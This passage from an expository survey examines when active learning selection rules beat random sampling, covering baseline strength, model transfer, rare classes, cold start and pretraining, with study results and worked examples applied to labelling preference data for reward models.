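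Weak training is especially misleading when labels are noisy, as preference labels are. Munjal and colleagues scrambled 20% of the labels that random sampling added in each round. The ordinary network stayed at 70% to 71% accuracy between 10,000 and 20,000 labels, while the regularized one climbed from 83.0% to 85.4%. A selection rule that reached 72% would have an unlimited saving factor over random sampling with the ordinary network, which showed no sign of reaching that accuracy, but it would save nothing over random sampling with the regularized network, which was already more accurate at 10,000 labels.

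### Which differences are luck

*Randomness is the Root of All Evil* (Ji, Kaestner and colleagues, 2023) examined how much the results depend on details unrelated to selection. The researchers ran seven active methods and random sampling on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and tested every pair of methods against each other after each batch of labels. Each method's penalty was the average share of these tests in which another method significantly beat it.

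Changing the starting labels, the network's initial weights or the hardware was enough to change the order of the active methods. With the same random seeds, Badge had a penalty of 0.08 on one model of Nvidia graphics processor and 0.26 on another. By default, some operations on these processors also give slightly different results each time they run. Badge's penalty was 0.04 when Ji and colleagues allowed this variation and 0.26 when they prevented it.

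Each of their tests used three trials and 90% confidence, so about one comparison in ten would come out significant even if the methods were identical. A difference between penalties of 0.01 and 0.04 therefore means very little. But chance can't plausibly explain random sampling's penalty of 0.67 on CIFAR-10, the worst of all eight methods.

Random sampling came last in Ji and colleagues' carefully controlled experiment, three years after Munjal and colleagues had found no significant difference between it and active methods. The two groups trained different networks in different ways. Ji and colleagues recommend stochastic gradient descent with basic flips and crops, which is milder augmentation than Munjal and colleagues used, so their result doesn't show what happens with stronger training. The active methods' advantage was smaller on CIFAR-100, where networks make more errors, which is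 consistent with the relation Mussmann and Liang found.

### What remained in 2025

Werner and colleagues tested the critique directly on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and 60,000 photographs of places such as bridges and restaurants. They first measured how much each technique helped on its own, using average accuracy over all rounds. The best selection rule on each dataset improved on plain random sampling by 1% to 4%. Augmentation and pretraining, applied to randomly chosen labeled examples, improved on plain random sampling by up to 60%. These are relative gains, so if plain random sampling averages 50% accuracy, a 4% gain adds two percentage points and a 60% gain adds thirty.

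Pretraining means that the network starts from weights it has already learned on other data or another task. Werner and colleagues tried two kinds. The first, SimCLR, learns from unlabelled images by matching altered copies of the same photograph. The second used weights trained on ImageNet, which has more than a million human labels. A new project can use these weights without paying for the labels, although the labels did take human work.

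Next, Werner and colleagues added the selection rules to the best combination of augmentation and pretraining for each dataset, which was ImageNet weights with Mixup. Mixup trains the network on blends of two photographs and their labels. Three rules still beat random sampling consistently, although the critique implied that nothing would be left to gain: Badge, Galaxy (which is based on a graph of the pool) and margin sampling. Margin sampling picks the images for which the network's two most likely answers are closest in probability. These three rules were practically tied. Core-set and another diversity-based rule didn't consistently beat random sampling.

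Werner and colleagues' study is the best answer so far to the claim that the gains vanish. They repeated every experiment 20 times and used paired tests, which compare two methods run by run instead of by their overall averages. Pairing can cancel luck that both methods share, such as an unusually helpful starting set, so it can detect smaller differences. A true gain of a point or less could easily be significant in their experiments but go undetected in Munjal and colleagues'.

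Werner and colleagues left the training settings, such as the learning rate, at their defaults because tuning them would use up extra labels and, they argue, favour uncertainty rules, which had done best in an earlier benchmark with tuned settings. But a tuned random baseline might close the remaining gap, given that Munjal and colleagues' baseline rose by six points when they changed the training algorithm. Nobody ran this experiment with tuned settings, so it isn't clear whether tuning would close the gap or favour the uncertainty rules.

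Werner and colleagues advise projects to use augmentation and pretraining first, and to add active learning only if they need the last few percentage points. The choice of active learning rule also matters. McEwen and colleagues cite a comparison of seven rules for labelling long sound recordings, in which only margin sampling never beat random sampling.

### Random sampling that knows where to look

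A baseline can also be weak because of how it samples. This is clearest in 3D medical scans, where annotators outline organs and tumours. Most of a scan is background, so a patch drawn uniformly at random often contains nothing to outline. An active method can beat this baseline just by selecting patches that contain organs.

*nnActive* (Lüth, Traub and colleagues, 2025) therefore added a smarter random rule. It draws a third of its patches uniformly. For each of the rest, it picks an organ or other structure at random and centres the patch on that structure or its border. In practice, a person would skim the scan to find the structure, which takes much less effort than tracing its outline. Like plain random sampling, the rule needs no trained model.

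The study compared its method with plain random sampling and five uncertainty rules on four collections of scans, with three label budgets for each. It took more than 7,500 training runs. Each model was evaluated by its Dice score, which is twice the volume shared by the predicted and true outlines, divided by the sum of their volumes.

All five uncertainty rules did better than random sampling. Against the smarter random rule, only the rule that picks patches by entropy won more often than it lost, and only slightly. The smarter random rule had the best average performance rank over all rounds, but its advantage came in earlier rounds, and it ranked below every uncertainty rule in the final one.

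The results also varied with the anatomy. On abdominal scans with 15 organs, the uncertainty rules sometimes missed the tiny adrenal glands so completely that the model scored zero on them, and a random rule that favoured organs did better at every budget. On kidney scans, that same random rule selected too little ordinary background, and its models marked tumours and kidneys where there were none. The uncertainty rules selected those background areas and generally did better.

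Patches with more organs also take longer to label, so part of the uncertainty rules' advantage over plain random sampling may have come from annotators doing more work.

Training the selection model for longer improved its choice of patches. Lüth and colleagues chose one set of patches with a model trained for 200 passes and another with a model trained for 500, then trained a final model on each set, for 500 passes in both cases. The patches chosen by the longer-trained model gave Dice scores 0.2 to 2.3 points higher.

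The same team then designed an active method to fix the weaknesses it had found (Lüth, Traub and colleagues, 2026, *Finally Outshining the Random Baseline*). The method chooses two-thirds of the patches evenly across the structures the model predicts, and adds noise to the scores in early rounds so that the patches are less alike. Across 24 settings, it was the only active method whose average score beat the smarter random rule. It still lost about 20% of its comparisons with that rule, and almost all of those losses were on the abdominal scans with the smallest budget.

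They also tried the method on four new datasets without adjusting it. The table shows the final Dice scores.

| Dataset | Plain random | Smarter random | New active method | All data labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver and liver tumours | 52.4 | 50.1 | 65.8 | 77.3 |
| 16 abdominal organs | 78.0 | 78.3 | 78.4 | 80.7 |
| 42 dental structures | 64.3 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 72.6 |
| Breast tumours | 58.2 | 45.1 | 68.6 | 71.0 |

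Active selection worked well on the breast scans, where the new method came within 2.4 points of a model trained on all the labels, while random sampling fell almost 13 points short. The new method still beat random sampling after Lüth and colleagues accounted for how much tissue annotators would have to outline. On the abdominal organs, however, choosing patches at random was about as good.

The smarter random rule did worse than plain random sampling on the liver and breast scans, so beating only the smarter rule there would be very little evidence that a method works. A selection method should have to beat both. For chatbot prompts, the equivalent of the smarter rule might be to draw the same number of prompts at random from each topic, which requires roughly sorting the pool by topic but doesn't require a reward model.

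## Do gains on one dataset or model carry over to another?

A project has to choose its selection rule before it has the labels to test one. Comparing several rules properly would mean labeling a large random sample, which active learning is meant to avoid. So projects pick a rule that did well in someone else's experiment, on different data and often with a different model. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025), a survey of people who work on language processing, describes this as an unsolved problem, because a set-up chosen in advance may do worse than expected, or even worse than random sampling.

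### When another model inherits the labels

Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, tried three selection rules on four text-sorting tasks, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones. They used a support vector machine (SVM), which is a simple classifier, and two small neural networks, a convolutional network and an LSTM. They measured accuracy after labelling 10% and 20% of each pool, and averaged ten runs.

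Lowell and colleagues found that at least one selection rule beat random sampling in 75% of the combinations of model, dataset and label budget. But a project must commit to a single rule, and individual rules beat random sampling only 61% of the time. When they trained a different model on the examples the first model had selected, those examples beat random ones only 37.5% of the time.

| Task | Same model: selection beat random | Different model: selection beat random |
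|---|---|---|
| Subjective or objective statement | 16 of 16 | 19 of 32 |
| Customer reviews | 10 of 16 | 10 of 32 |
| Types of question | 7 of 16 | 8 of 32 |
| Film reviews | 6 of 16 | 11 of 32 |
| All | 39 of 64 | 48 of 128 |

One easy dataset accounts for much of the success. Without it, selection won 23 of 48 comparisons when the model stayed the same, about what chance would give. The worst losses were also larger than the largest gain, which was 3.7 points. On customer reviews, a convolutional network got 65.2% when it trained on examples that a committee of LSTMs had picked, and 74.1% when it trained on random ones.

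Selection was more reliable on another task, marking the names of people, places and organisations in text. It matched or beat random sampling in every comparison, even when the selected data trained a different model from the one that chose it, but its advantage never exceeded 1.7 points.

Uncertainty sampling selects examples near the current model's boundary between classes, so the selected data suit that model. A second model may have a different boundary. Its training set then contains too many examples near the first model's boundary and too few near its own. A random sample would at least have kept the dataset's usual mix of examples.

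AI developers replace their base models every few months, so if a project uses today's reward model to choose comparisons, the saving will probably have to carry over to several later models.

Results are better for models that have already learned from large amounts of text. In *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*, Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023) took labeled data selected with one model and used it to train another, testing BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They used four datasets and three selection rules, collected 1,500 labels in steps of 50, and repeated each experiment with 20 starting sets. Of the 72 transfers from one model to another, 40 did significantly better than random sampling, 15 made no clear difference and 17 did worse. When they ignored the first 500 labels, 56 did better and only 5 did worse.

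The selection rule affected transfer more than the pair of models did. Entropy sampling accounted for 11 of the 17 bad transfers, and Badge for only 2. Jelenić and colleagues suggest that Badge samples along the whole border between classes from the start, while entropy sampling covers one part at a time, in an order that differs between models. Transfers did go better when two models would have picked similar examples in a similar order, but the correlation was weak (between −0.11 and −0.38, depending on the dataset).

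A new base model probably resembles its predecessor more than an LSTM resembles an SVM, so these results are the better guide for alignment. They are still only a rough guide, because all three models date from 2018 to 2020 and the experiment involved classifying text, not judging which of two responses is better.

### How often a single rule wins

Pretraining alone doesn't make selection reliable. In *On the Fragility of Active Learners for Text Classification*, Ghose and Nguyen (2024) compared four selection rules with random sampling on five datasets, using seven combinations of text features and classifier and two batch sizes. They ran each of the 350 resulting set-ups three times, up to 5,000 labels. They tuned the model in every round and corrected its probabilities where necessary, which many studies don't do.

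The rules did worse than random sampling in 52% of the comparisons. On average, selection lowered the F1 score by 0.74%. (This version of the F1 score measures accuracy while giving every class equal weight.)

But the average combines very different results for two types of model. The rules lost 59% of the time in the six combinations that fed features from a frozen, pretrained model into a simple classifier, but only 8% of the time in the seventh, which trained the whole of RoBERTa on the labels. Ghose and Nguyen also estimated that the choice of model affected the gain more than the choice of rule did. RoBERTa is the more relevant case here because projects usually train the whole network when they build a reward model.

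RoBERTa's average gain was about 1%. If random sampling scores an F1 of 90, a 1% gain raises it to 90.9, which is about 9% fewer errors if F1 is treated as accuracy. On a learning curve with b = 0.5, that reduction would correspond to a saving factor of about 1.2.

*A Cross-Domain Benchmark for Active Learning* (Werner, Burchert and colleagues, 2024) covered more kinds of data (images, text and tables of measurements). It compared 11 selection rules with random sampling on seven real datasets and two artificial ones, and repeated every experiment 50 times. It also tested most of the datasets in a second form, using features from a network trained without labels.

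In 46 of the 47 settings across the real datasets and all batch sizes, at least one rule had a higher average accuracy than random sampling. But individual rules beat random sampling in only 319 of 517 comparisons (62%), almost the same share as in Lowell and colleagues' experiment. Badge won in 43 settings and margin sampling in 41, while TypiClust, a clustering rule designed for very small label budgets, won in only 13.

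No two kinds of data had the same three best rules for choosing which examples to label. Least-confidence sampling, which picks the examples whose most likely label has the lowest probability, had the best average rank of the 11 rules on CIFAR-10 and the worst on a dataset of DNA sequences. Random sampling came last on photographs of clothing, but on handwritten digits it beat seven of the rules.

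Batch size mattered even more. The table covers the six tasks that Werner and colleagues tested with all five of these batch sizes, giving 66 comparisons per column.

| Labels per batch | 1 | 5 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons in which a rule beat random sampling | 55 | 52 | 38 | 33 | 25 |

These tasks had label budgets of only 300 to 600, so batches of 100 allowed just a few rounds of selection. A batch of 100 would matter much less in a project with 50,000 labels. But a project that sends its annotators a third of the work at once will probably get results like those in the last column.

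These figures probably overstate the benefit of active learning, because Werner and colleagues deliberately chose datasets on which it had room to help. They also used no data augmentation.

Their repeats show how easily a small study can mislead. They ran margin sampling 100 times on one dataset, where its true average was above random sampling's, then drew small groups of those runs to mimic published experiments. Some groups of three or five runs put margin sampling below random sampling. They also ranked all the methods twice, using three runs per method each time, and TypiClust's average rank on that dataset moved from 5.7 to 10.0. Ghose and Nguyen also used three runs per set-up, so their overall averages are more trustworthy than any single result.

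### A grid of 4.6 million runs

Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*, wanted to know why published comparisons contradict one another. They suspected the hyperparameters, the settings that an experimenter chooses before a run begins. Earlier studies had usually varied one or two of these and fixed the rest arbitrarily. Gonsior's group varied all of the following together:

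- 92 datasets, with between 100 and 20,000 examples each
- 28 implementations of selection rules from several software packages, including two of random sampling and two oracles
- 6 batch sizes, from 1 to 100
- 3 models: a small neural network, an SVM and a random forest (a collection of decision trees)
- 100 repeats, from 5 ways of splitting off the test data and 20 starting sets for each

Combining these gives 4,636,800 runs. The largest earlier study they found had at most 140,625. The experiment took about 3.6 million processor hours, or roughly 410 years on a single processor. They limited each round of selection to five minutes, assuming annotators would wait about as long as a coffee break, and more than 98% of the runs finished.

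They then changed one setting at a time and measured the correlation between the results before and after each change. A correlation of 1 means that the change made no difference.

| Setting | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|
| Dataset | Very large: correlations ranged from about 0.3 to 1 |
| Batch size | Large: small and large batches ranked the rules very differently |
| Summary of the learning curve | Large: early rounds, late rounds and the overall average could favour different rules |
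| Software package | Sometimes large: two versions of one rule had a correlation of only 0.445 |
| Model | Small for accuracy, but the SVM ranked the rules very differently from the random forest |
| Test split and starting labels | Small, once the experiment covered enough other variation |

The effect of the software is the most surprising result, because two programs that implement the same rule should pick the same examples. Two versions of QUIRE, which looks for examples that are both informative and typical of the pool, had a correlation of only 0.445. In one package, three different uncertainty rules behaved more like one another than like the same rules in other packages. Some of the difference between versions is chance, since even the two versions of random sampling had a correlation of only 0.785. But QUIRE's correlation was far lower, so when a paper reports that a rule failed,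 the cause may be the code.

Gonsior and colleagues' results cast doubt on their conclusion that the choice of model matters only slightly and that researchers can safely fix it. The SVM changed the ranking considerably, and when they held either the model or the batch size fixed, no smaller set of runs could reproduce the full ranking with a correlation of 0.95 or more.

They also estimated how much of the grid a researcher would need by drawing 100 random subsets of each of several sizes and comparing each subset's ranking of the rules with the full grid's ranking. Below about 2,000 runs, the agreement varied so much that two studies of the same size could easily reach opposite conclusions. From about 4,000 runs, the correlation was almost always between 0.8 and 1.

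The 4,000 runs are less than 0.1% of the grid, so an ordinary research group could make a reliable comparison. But those runs were spread across the grid. Running one model on one dataset 4,000 times would give a very precise answer that might not apply to other models or datasets. Ghose and Nguyen's study had 1,050 runs, which by this standard is too few to determine which rule is best, though that doesn't undermine their finding that the average gain was close to zero.

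In the final ranking of the whole grid, only the margin-based rules beat random sampling. On most datasets, the rules differed by less than one percentage point, and every rule did badly in at least one setting. The ranking slightly understates how well the slower rules did, because a run that crashed or exceeded the time limit counted as zero.

Preference labelling has only two possible labels, so margin, entropy and least-confidence sampling all pick the same examples. Margin sampling's success therefore doesn't make it a better rule than the other two for preference labelling. The grid also contained no language models or preference data, and its datasets had at most 20,000 examples.

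### Examples that a model can't learn

Some of the variation between datasets comes from what the pool contains. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested eight active learning methods on visual question answering, in which a model answers written questions about photographs. The tests used five models and four pools of 4,000 to 900,000 questions. No method consistently beat random sampling, and some did worse.

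The usual remedies did not beat random sampling. Larger starting sets helped a little, but diversity rules, better uncertainty estimates, and smaller problems with only 20 possible answers about sports or food did not help.

The trouble came from groups of questions that the models couldn't learn. Karamcheti and colleagues call these groups collective outliers, because each question in them looks ordinary on its own. Some questions required the model to read text in the photograph ("What is the word on the wall?"), some depended on outside knowledge, such as the meaning of a symbol on a car, and some had several correct answers ("What is on the shelf?").

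An uncertainty rule tends to select questions the model can't learn from, because the model's uncertainty about them is high. Labeling them doesn't reduce that uncertainty, so the rule keeps selecting more of the same kind. Suppose that 20% of a pool is unlearnable and a project has a budget for 1,000 labels. Random sampling wastes about 200 of them and leaves about 800 useful ones. If a selection rule picks unlearnable examples half the time, it leaves only 500 useful labels, and each has to help 1.6 times as much as a useful label from random sampling to match the overall gain.

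To find the outliers, Karamcheti and colleagues recorded a model's confidence in the correct answer each time it saw a question in training. If the confidence stayed low and hardly changed, they called the question hard to learn. Both least-confidence sampling and BALD favoured these questions. This counts against BALD, a kind of committee rule that should in theory ignore label noise.

Removing the outliers from the pool let the active methods reach the same accuracy with fewer labels. A real project couldn't easily do this, because the test for outliers uses the correct answers, so the project would have to pay for the labels first. It could instead run the test on an early random sample and then exclude the types of question that turn out to be unlearnable.

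Werner and colleagues built an artificial dataset with two easily separated clusters and a patch of noisy examples near the border between them. When labels were requested one at a time, margin sampling averaged 70.4% accuracy, compared with 72.1% for random sampling and 73.0% for core-set, a diversity rule. The noisy examples hurt both margin sampling and Badge, which had done so well on the real data.

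Preference data may contain many examples like this, including near-ties and pairs in which one response is worse for a reason the reward model can't detect, such as a factual error in a field that its training data barely covers.

### Rare classes and messy pools

Selection is most likely to beat random sampling when most of the pool is irrelevant. Ashouritaklimi and Rainforth (2026), in *Active Learning with Task-Driven Representations for Messy Pools*, describe three ways this happens. Some classes may be much rarer than others. The pool may contain classes that nobody needs, such as pictures of cats and horses when the task is to tell dog breeds apart. Or the examples may differ in ways that don't matter, as when brain scans come from different machines.

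The possible saving is easiest to see with a rare class. Suppose that 1% of chatbot responses contain dangerous advice, and a project needs 50 such responses to train a classifier to detect them. The number of labels it needs is

labels = positive examples wanted / share of positives among the labelled examples

If 1% of examples are harmful, random sampling takes about 5,000 labels to find 50 harmful ones. If a selection rule raises the share to 10%, about 500 labels are enough, a saving factor of 10. Label noise and a flat learning curve don't limit this gain much, because it comes from skipping obviously harmless examples.

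The whole project would save less than that, because the rule first needs positive examples to learn from. A random starting set of 500 contains about five. Finding the other 45 at a rate of 10% takes 450 more labels, for a total of 950 and a saving factor of 5.3. A random test set with 50 positives, to check how many dangerous responses the classifier misses, would take another 5,000 labels with either method. The totals would then be 5,950 labels with the rule and 10,000 with random sampling, a saving factor of 1.7.

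*Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation* reported that in image experiments, too, gains were generally larger on datasets where some classes were rarer than others. The very large saving Google reported for its advertising classifier also came from a task with a rare class.

The rule has to be able to tell what is relevant, however. Ashouritaklimi and Rainforth warn that a model's uncertainty is often highest on irrelevant examples. A classifier of dog breeds may be very unsure about a photograph of a horse, and plain uncertainty sampling would keep asking for more horses. They use a rule called EPIG, which considers the inputs on which the finished model will have to work:

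score(x) = average over target inputs x* of [uncertainty about x* now − expected uncertainty about x* after labelling x]

Here uncertainty means entropy. A label on the horse would hardly change the model's predictions about dogs, so it scores close to zero.

EPIG can only do this if the model represents inputs as similar when they are alike in the ways that matter. Many systems use fixed features from a network trained on the pool without labels. If the pool is mostly horses, much of what that network learns will be about horses. When Ashouritaklimi and Rainforth trained such networks on increasingly messy pools, the accuracy of active learning with EPIG fell. They then tried two ways of periodically updating the features with the labels collected so far, and both improved the results.

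A classifier that flags dangerous responses could therefore benefit a lot from selection, but the argument doesn't extend directly to preference labels. When a project shuffles the order of the responses, "A is better" and "B is better" are about equally common, so neither label is rare. Some types of prompt can be rare, such as questions about a drug overdose, but seeking them out helps mainly when average accuracy isn't the project's only goal.

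## Why can active selection lose to random sampling when labels are few?

Most selection rules rely on a model to decide what people should label, but at the start of a project that model has had almost no labels to learn from, which is called the cold-start problem. For example, ten random photographs from a pool with ten equally common classes cover only six or seven of the classes on average. If none of them shows a truck, a network trained on them may confidently classify every truck as a car. A rule that selects the photographs the network is least certain about then skips the trucks and selects more animals that might be cats or dogs. Random sampling doesn't use the network's predictions, so about one in ten of the photographs it draws is a truck.

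### First choices that miss whole classes

In *Making Your First Choice*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2022) let each selection rule choose a small first batch on three collections of medical images, then measured the share of classes that appeared in the batch.

| Rule | Bowel tissue (26 images, 9 classes) | Organs in CT scans (69 images, 11 classes) | Blood cells (23 images, 8 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
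| Random sampling | 95% | 98% | 94% |
| Margin | 78% | 82% | 75% |
| Entropy | 33% | 73% | 63% |
| BALD | 44% | 64% | 88% |
| VAAL | 11% | 18% | 13% |
| Core-set | 78% | 100% | 88% |
| Chen and colleagues' clustering rule | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All 26 tissue images VAAL chose came from a single class, so a model trained on them could not learn to tell any two tissues apart.

Chen and colleagues say active selection loses because it picks too many examples from a few classes and favors outliers. To test the first cause, they used the true labels to balance each rule's choices across the classes. With 499 tissue images, balancing raised margin sampling from 91.0 to 97.9 on a measure of how well the model ranks examples (100 is perfect), above random sampling's 96.4. Class bias therefore explains why margin sampling had lost on the tissue images. It doesn't explain the loss with 345 CT images,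 where margin sampling stayed at about 86 after balancing while random sampling scored 93.

Preference labels have no rare class to miss, but a rule could still miss whole kinds of prompt in the same way.

Active selection can fail to beat random sampling for hundreds of labels. In *Direct Acquisition Optimization for Low-Budget Active Learning*, Zhao, Jiang and Chen (2024) started with 10 labels on CIFAR-10 and added 10 at a time for 50 rounds. Almost all of the seven established selection rules they tried failed to beat random sampling below 500 labels, and none beat it reliably below 100. They used only one dataset and five repeats, and the experiment helped motivate their own new method, but other groups had reported the same pattern.

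### Why small and large budgets need opposite examples

The usual explanation for cold start is that a barely trained network estimates its own uncertainty badly. Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, tested whether better estimates would help. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-10's labels and used its uncertainty to choose examples for a second network, which began with 10 labels and gained 10 per round. Over 100 trained models, this did even worse than ordinary uncertainty sampling. Hacohen and colleagues suggest that ordinary uncertainty sampling does better because its estimates are so poor that its choices are closer to random.

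Hard examples, then, seem to be the wrong ones to label first, even when a rule identifies them correctly. Hacohen and colleagues explain this with a model in which the data fall into an easy region and a hard one, and the learner masters each separately. Here is an example in the same spirit. The easy region holds 80% of cases and the hard region 20%, and a label in the hard region teaches a fifth as much. After k₁ easy labels and k₂ hard ones,

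error = 0.8 × e^(−k₁) + 0.2 × e^(−0.2 × k₂)

| Total labels | Split | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Both easy | 0.31 |
| 2 | Random (1.6 easy and 0.4 hard on average) | 0.35 |
| 2 | Both hard | 0.93 |
| 20 | Random (16 easy and 4 hard on average) | 0.09 |
| 20 | 5 easy and 15 hard | 0.015 |

The first easy label lowers the error by 0.51, while the first hard label lowers it by only 0.04. Once random sampling has placed 16 labels in the easy region, more labels there no longer help, and nearly all the remaining error is in the hard region. It is therefore better to sample the easy region more heavily than random sampling does when there are fewer than about 4 labels, and the hard region more heavily when there are more.

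With 2 labels, active selection also has more to lose than to gain. Random sampling would need only 2.3 labels to match the best choice, while the worst choice does far worse than random sampling. With 20 labels, random sampling would need about 64 to match the better split, a saving factor of 3.2.

The example assumes that somebody knows which region is which and that error can fall to zero, which label noise prevents. It also assumes exponential learning curves. Hacohen and colleagues prove the reversal for errors that fall faster than any power law, but many real curves are close to power laws. Replacing e^(−x) with (1 + x)^(−b) in the example keeps the reversal but delays it to about 13 labels when b = 0.5 and about 75 when b = 0.1. If preference data do have very flat learning curves, their cold start could last for many labels.

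### Rules that start with typical examples

Hacohen and colleagues turned the idea into a rule called TypiClust, which needs no labels to get started. It first trains a network on the unlabelled pool to get useful features. It then divides the pool into as many clusters as there will be labels after the next batch, takes the largest clusters that contain no label yet, and picks the most typical example from each:

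typicality(x) = 1 / (average distance from x to its 20 nearest neighbours)

Clustering keeps the batch varied, and the typicality score excludes unusual examples. Picking a random member of each cluster did worse than using both, and so did picking the most typical examples without clustering, which tends to select near-copies of one image.

With 1 to 10 labels per class in each round, TypiClust beat random sampling by a wide margin on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and subsets of ImageNet, while the older rules did no better than random. With semi-supervised training, ten labels chosen by TypiClust gave 93.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which Hacohen and colleagues report as a 39.4% improvement over random selection. Some of that improvement comes from covering the classes, since ten random labels usually leave out three or four. But TypiClust also beat a random sample balanced across the classes. At large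 budgets it fell behind the other rules, as the theory predicts.

ProbCover, which Yehuda, Dekel and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens*, starts from the failure of core-set. Core-set tries to leave no example far from a labelled one. With five labels to spend, the way to do that is to place them near the edges of the data, where the outliers are. ProbCover gives up on covering everything. It draws a ball of fixed radius around each labelled example and tries to get as much of the pool as possible inside the balls. For a classifier that copies the label of the nearest labelled example, Yehuda and colleagues prove that

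error ≤ (1 − coverage) + (1 − purity)

Coverage is the share of the data inside the balls, and purity is the share of possible balls that contain only one class. If the balls cover 60% of the data and purity is 95%, the error is at most 45%. Enlarging a few balls to cover all the data would put different classes in the same ball, and the bound could easily rise to an uninformative 100%.

ProbCover's radius has to be set without labels. Yehuda and colleagues cluster the pool, treat the clusters as classes, and take the largest radius at which 95% of the balls contain points from only one cluster. Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland (2024, *Uncertainty Herding*) call ProbCover sensitive to the radius, and replace the ball's hard edge with a similarity that decreases with distance. This version, MaxHerding, reliably beat ProbCover in earlier work by Bae's group.

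Their newer rule, Uncertainty Herding, is meant to work at every budget. It chooses the set of labelled examples S that maximises

average over the pool of [uncertainty about x × similarity of x to the nearest example in S]

Two settings change as labels accumulate. The first lowers the network's confidence to match its accuracy on held-out labels. When the network has learned little, its confidence is then about equally low on every example, and the rule reduces to choosing representative examples. The second shrinks the distance within which examples count as similar, until each example covers little more than itself and the rule becomes uncertainty sampling. The table shows the average gain over random sampling in percentage points of accuracy.

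| Rule | CIFAR-10, small budget | CIFAR-10, medium | CIFAR-10, large | ImageNet, small | ImageNet, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | −1.8 | −1.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Margin | −0.4 | −0.1 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Badge | −0.5 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Core-set | −2.7 | −13 | −10 | −6.6 | −12 |
| TypiClust | 3.7 | 4.9 | −0.8 | 4.9 | −9.9 |
| MaxHerding | 5.0 | 6.2 | 0.1 | 10.6 | −1.2 |
| Uncertainty Herding | 5.5 | 7.8 | 3.0 | 11.2 | 2.0 |

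Uncertainty Herding had the largest gain in all 13 combinations of dataset and budget that Bae and colleagues report, including these five, but they set the boundaries between small, medium and large budgets by hand. It did less well when *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning* (Machnio, Nielsen and Mehdipour Ghazi, 2026) ranked the rules at each budget. TypiClust led at the smallest budgets, and Uncertainty Herding rose mainly at the middle ones. Uncertainty Herding still looks like the safest of these rules for a project that can't predict its budget.

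### Does pretraining remove the cold start?

A network that already has good features needs fewer labels before its uncertainty estimates become useful. In the ImageNet columns above, Bae and colleagues trained only a small classifier on top of a fixed pretrained network, and even entropy and margin sampling beat random sampling at small budgets. Huseljic and colleagues used another pretrained network and found moderate gains at small budgets from both margin sampling and TypiClust. So pretraining can keep uncertainty rules from doing worse than random sampling. Rules that pick typical examples still gained several times as much in Bae and colleagues' test, which suggests that easy examples are more useful at small budgets even when the uncertainty estimates are no longer bad.

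Machnio and colleagues tried to measure how much pretraining shortens the early phase. They tracked several quantities as labels accumulated, such as how closely the labelled set matched the pool's mix of classes, and looked for points where the trends bent. They describe three phases, in which the best examples to label are first typical ones, then widely spread ones, and finally those the model is uncertain about. On CIFAR-100, the second and third phases began at 6,700 and 37,900 labels for a network trained from scratch, and at 700 and 11,000 with SimCLR pretraining.

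The second of those figures is uncertain because it depends on the number of phases assumed. Four or five phases scored better than three on Machnio and colleagues' own statistical criterion, and with four, the pretrained network changed phase at 700, 7,500 and 16,400 labels. The first change stayed at 700 either way. On this evidence, pretraining cuts the earliest phase to about a tenth of its length but doesn't eliminate it.

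The gains also depend on which pretrained network supplies the features. On 100 classes of ImageNet, Machnio and colleagues found that TypiClust barely beat random sampling with features from BYOL but passed 50% accuracy with features from MoCo v3 at the same budget. Yuan and Hong (2024) saw a similar spread in *Foundation Model Makes Clustering A Better Initialization For Cold-Start Active Learning*, where they used clustering to choose chest X-rays for a classifier of collapsed lungs. With 40 labels, features from one network gave a score of 0.62 out of 1, and features from another gave 0.37. Other groups had pretrained both networks on medical images. Random sampling was often the second-best method from 60 labels upwards, though its results were the least stable.

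*MedCAL-Bench* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test, with 14 pretrained networks and 7 label-free selection rules tried on 7 medical datasets. In its tables, which group the networks into three families and average over three budgets, selection beat random sampling in fewer than half of the 147 combinations of dataset, rule and family. The paper nevertheless concludes that most of the methods beat random selection on most datasets. The best pairing of rule and family was RepDiv, which looks for examples that resemble the pool but not one another, with features from the DINO family. It beat random sampling on six of the seven datasets, but its lead was less than half a point on three of those six, and a project would have had to know in advance to choose that pairing.

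Results on tabular data are more encouraging. *Active In-Context Learning for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested TabPFN, a pretrained model that reads the labelled rows as input and needs no retraining. With up to 100 labels, TabPFN combined with active selection had the best average performance on 15 of 20 datasets. The comparison included other kinds of model, so selection doesn't explain all of the advantage, and on several datasets TabPFN did as well or better with randomly chosen rows.

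Even a well-chosen first batch of labels may not help for long. Mirzaee, Fallah Estalkhzir and Mohammadi (2026), in *Enhancing Active Learning Performance with Initial Data Selection Based on Foundation Models*, trained a network to find objects in aerial photographs. They chose the first 50 images either at random or by clustering features from a pretrained model, then used the same uncertainty rule to choose the rest. The clustered start led by 43.8 to 37.2 on a standard measure of detection accuracy, and the random start took more than two further rounds to reach 43.8. By the fifth round, the scores were 56.9 and 56.4. On a second dataset, of aquarium animals, the lead shrank from 3.9 points to 1.2. The better start would help a project that stops after the first round or two, but would probably make little difference to one that collects many more labels.

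In *Are Candidate Models Really Needed for Active Learning?*, Mohan, Manjunath and colleagues (2026) used a network with random weights to choose the first batch. Picking the network's least confident examples in every round mostly worked better than starting with its most confident ones. This is weak evidence against Hacohen and colleagues, because an untrained network's confidence has little to do with whether an example is typical.

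Reward models start from pretrained language models, so results from pretrained models are the relevant ones for alignment. The closest evidence so far comes from text classification. In Jelenić and colleagues' experiments with BERT and related models, excluding the first 500 labels removed most of the cases in which selected data did worse than random data. This suggests a cold start of a few hundred labels, which matters little to a project that collects 50,000 comparisons but would take up a large part of one that can afford only 1,000 judgements from doctors.

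### Finding out which phase a project is in

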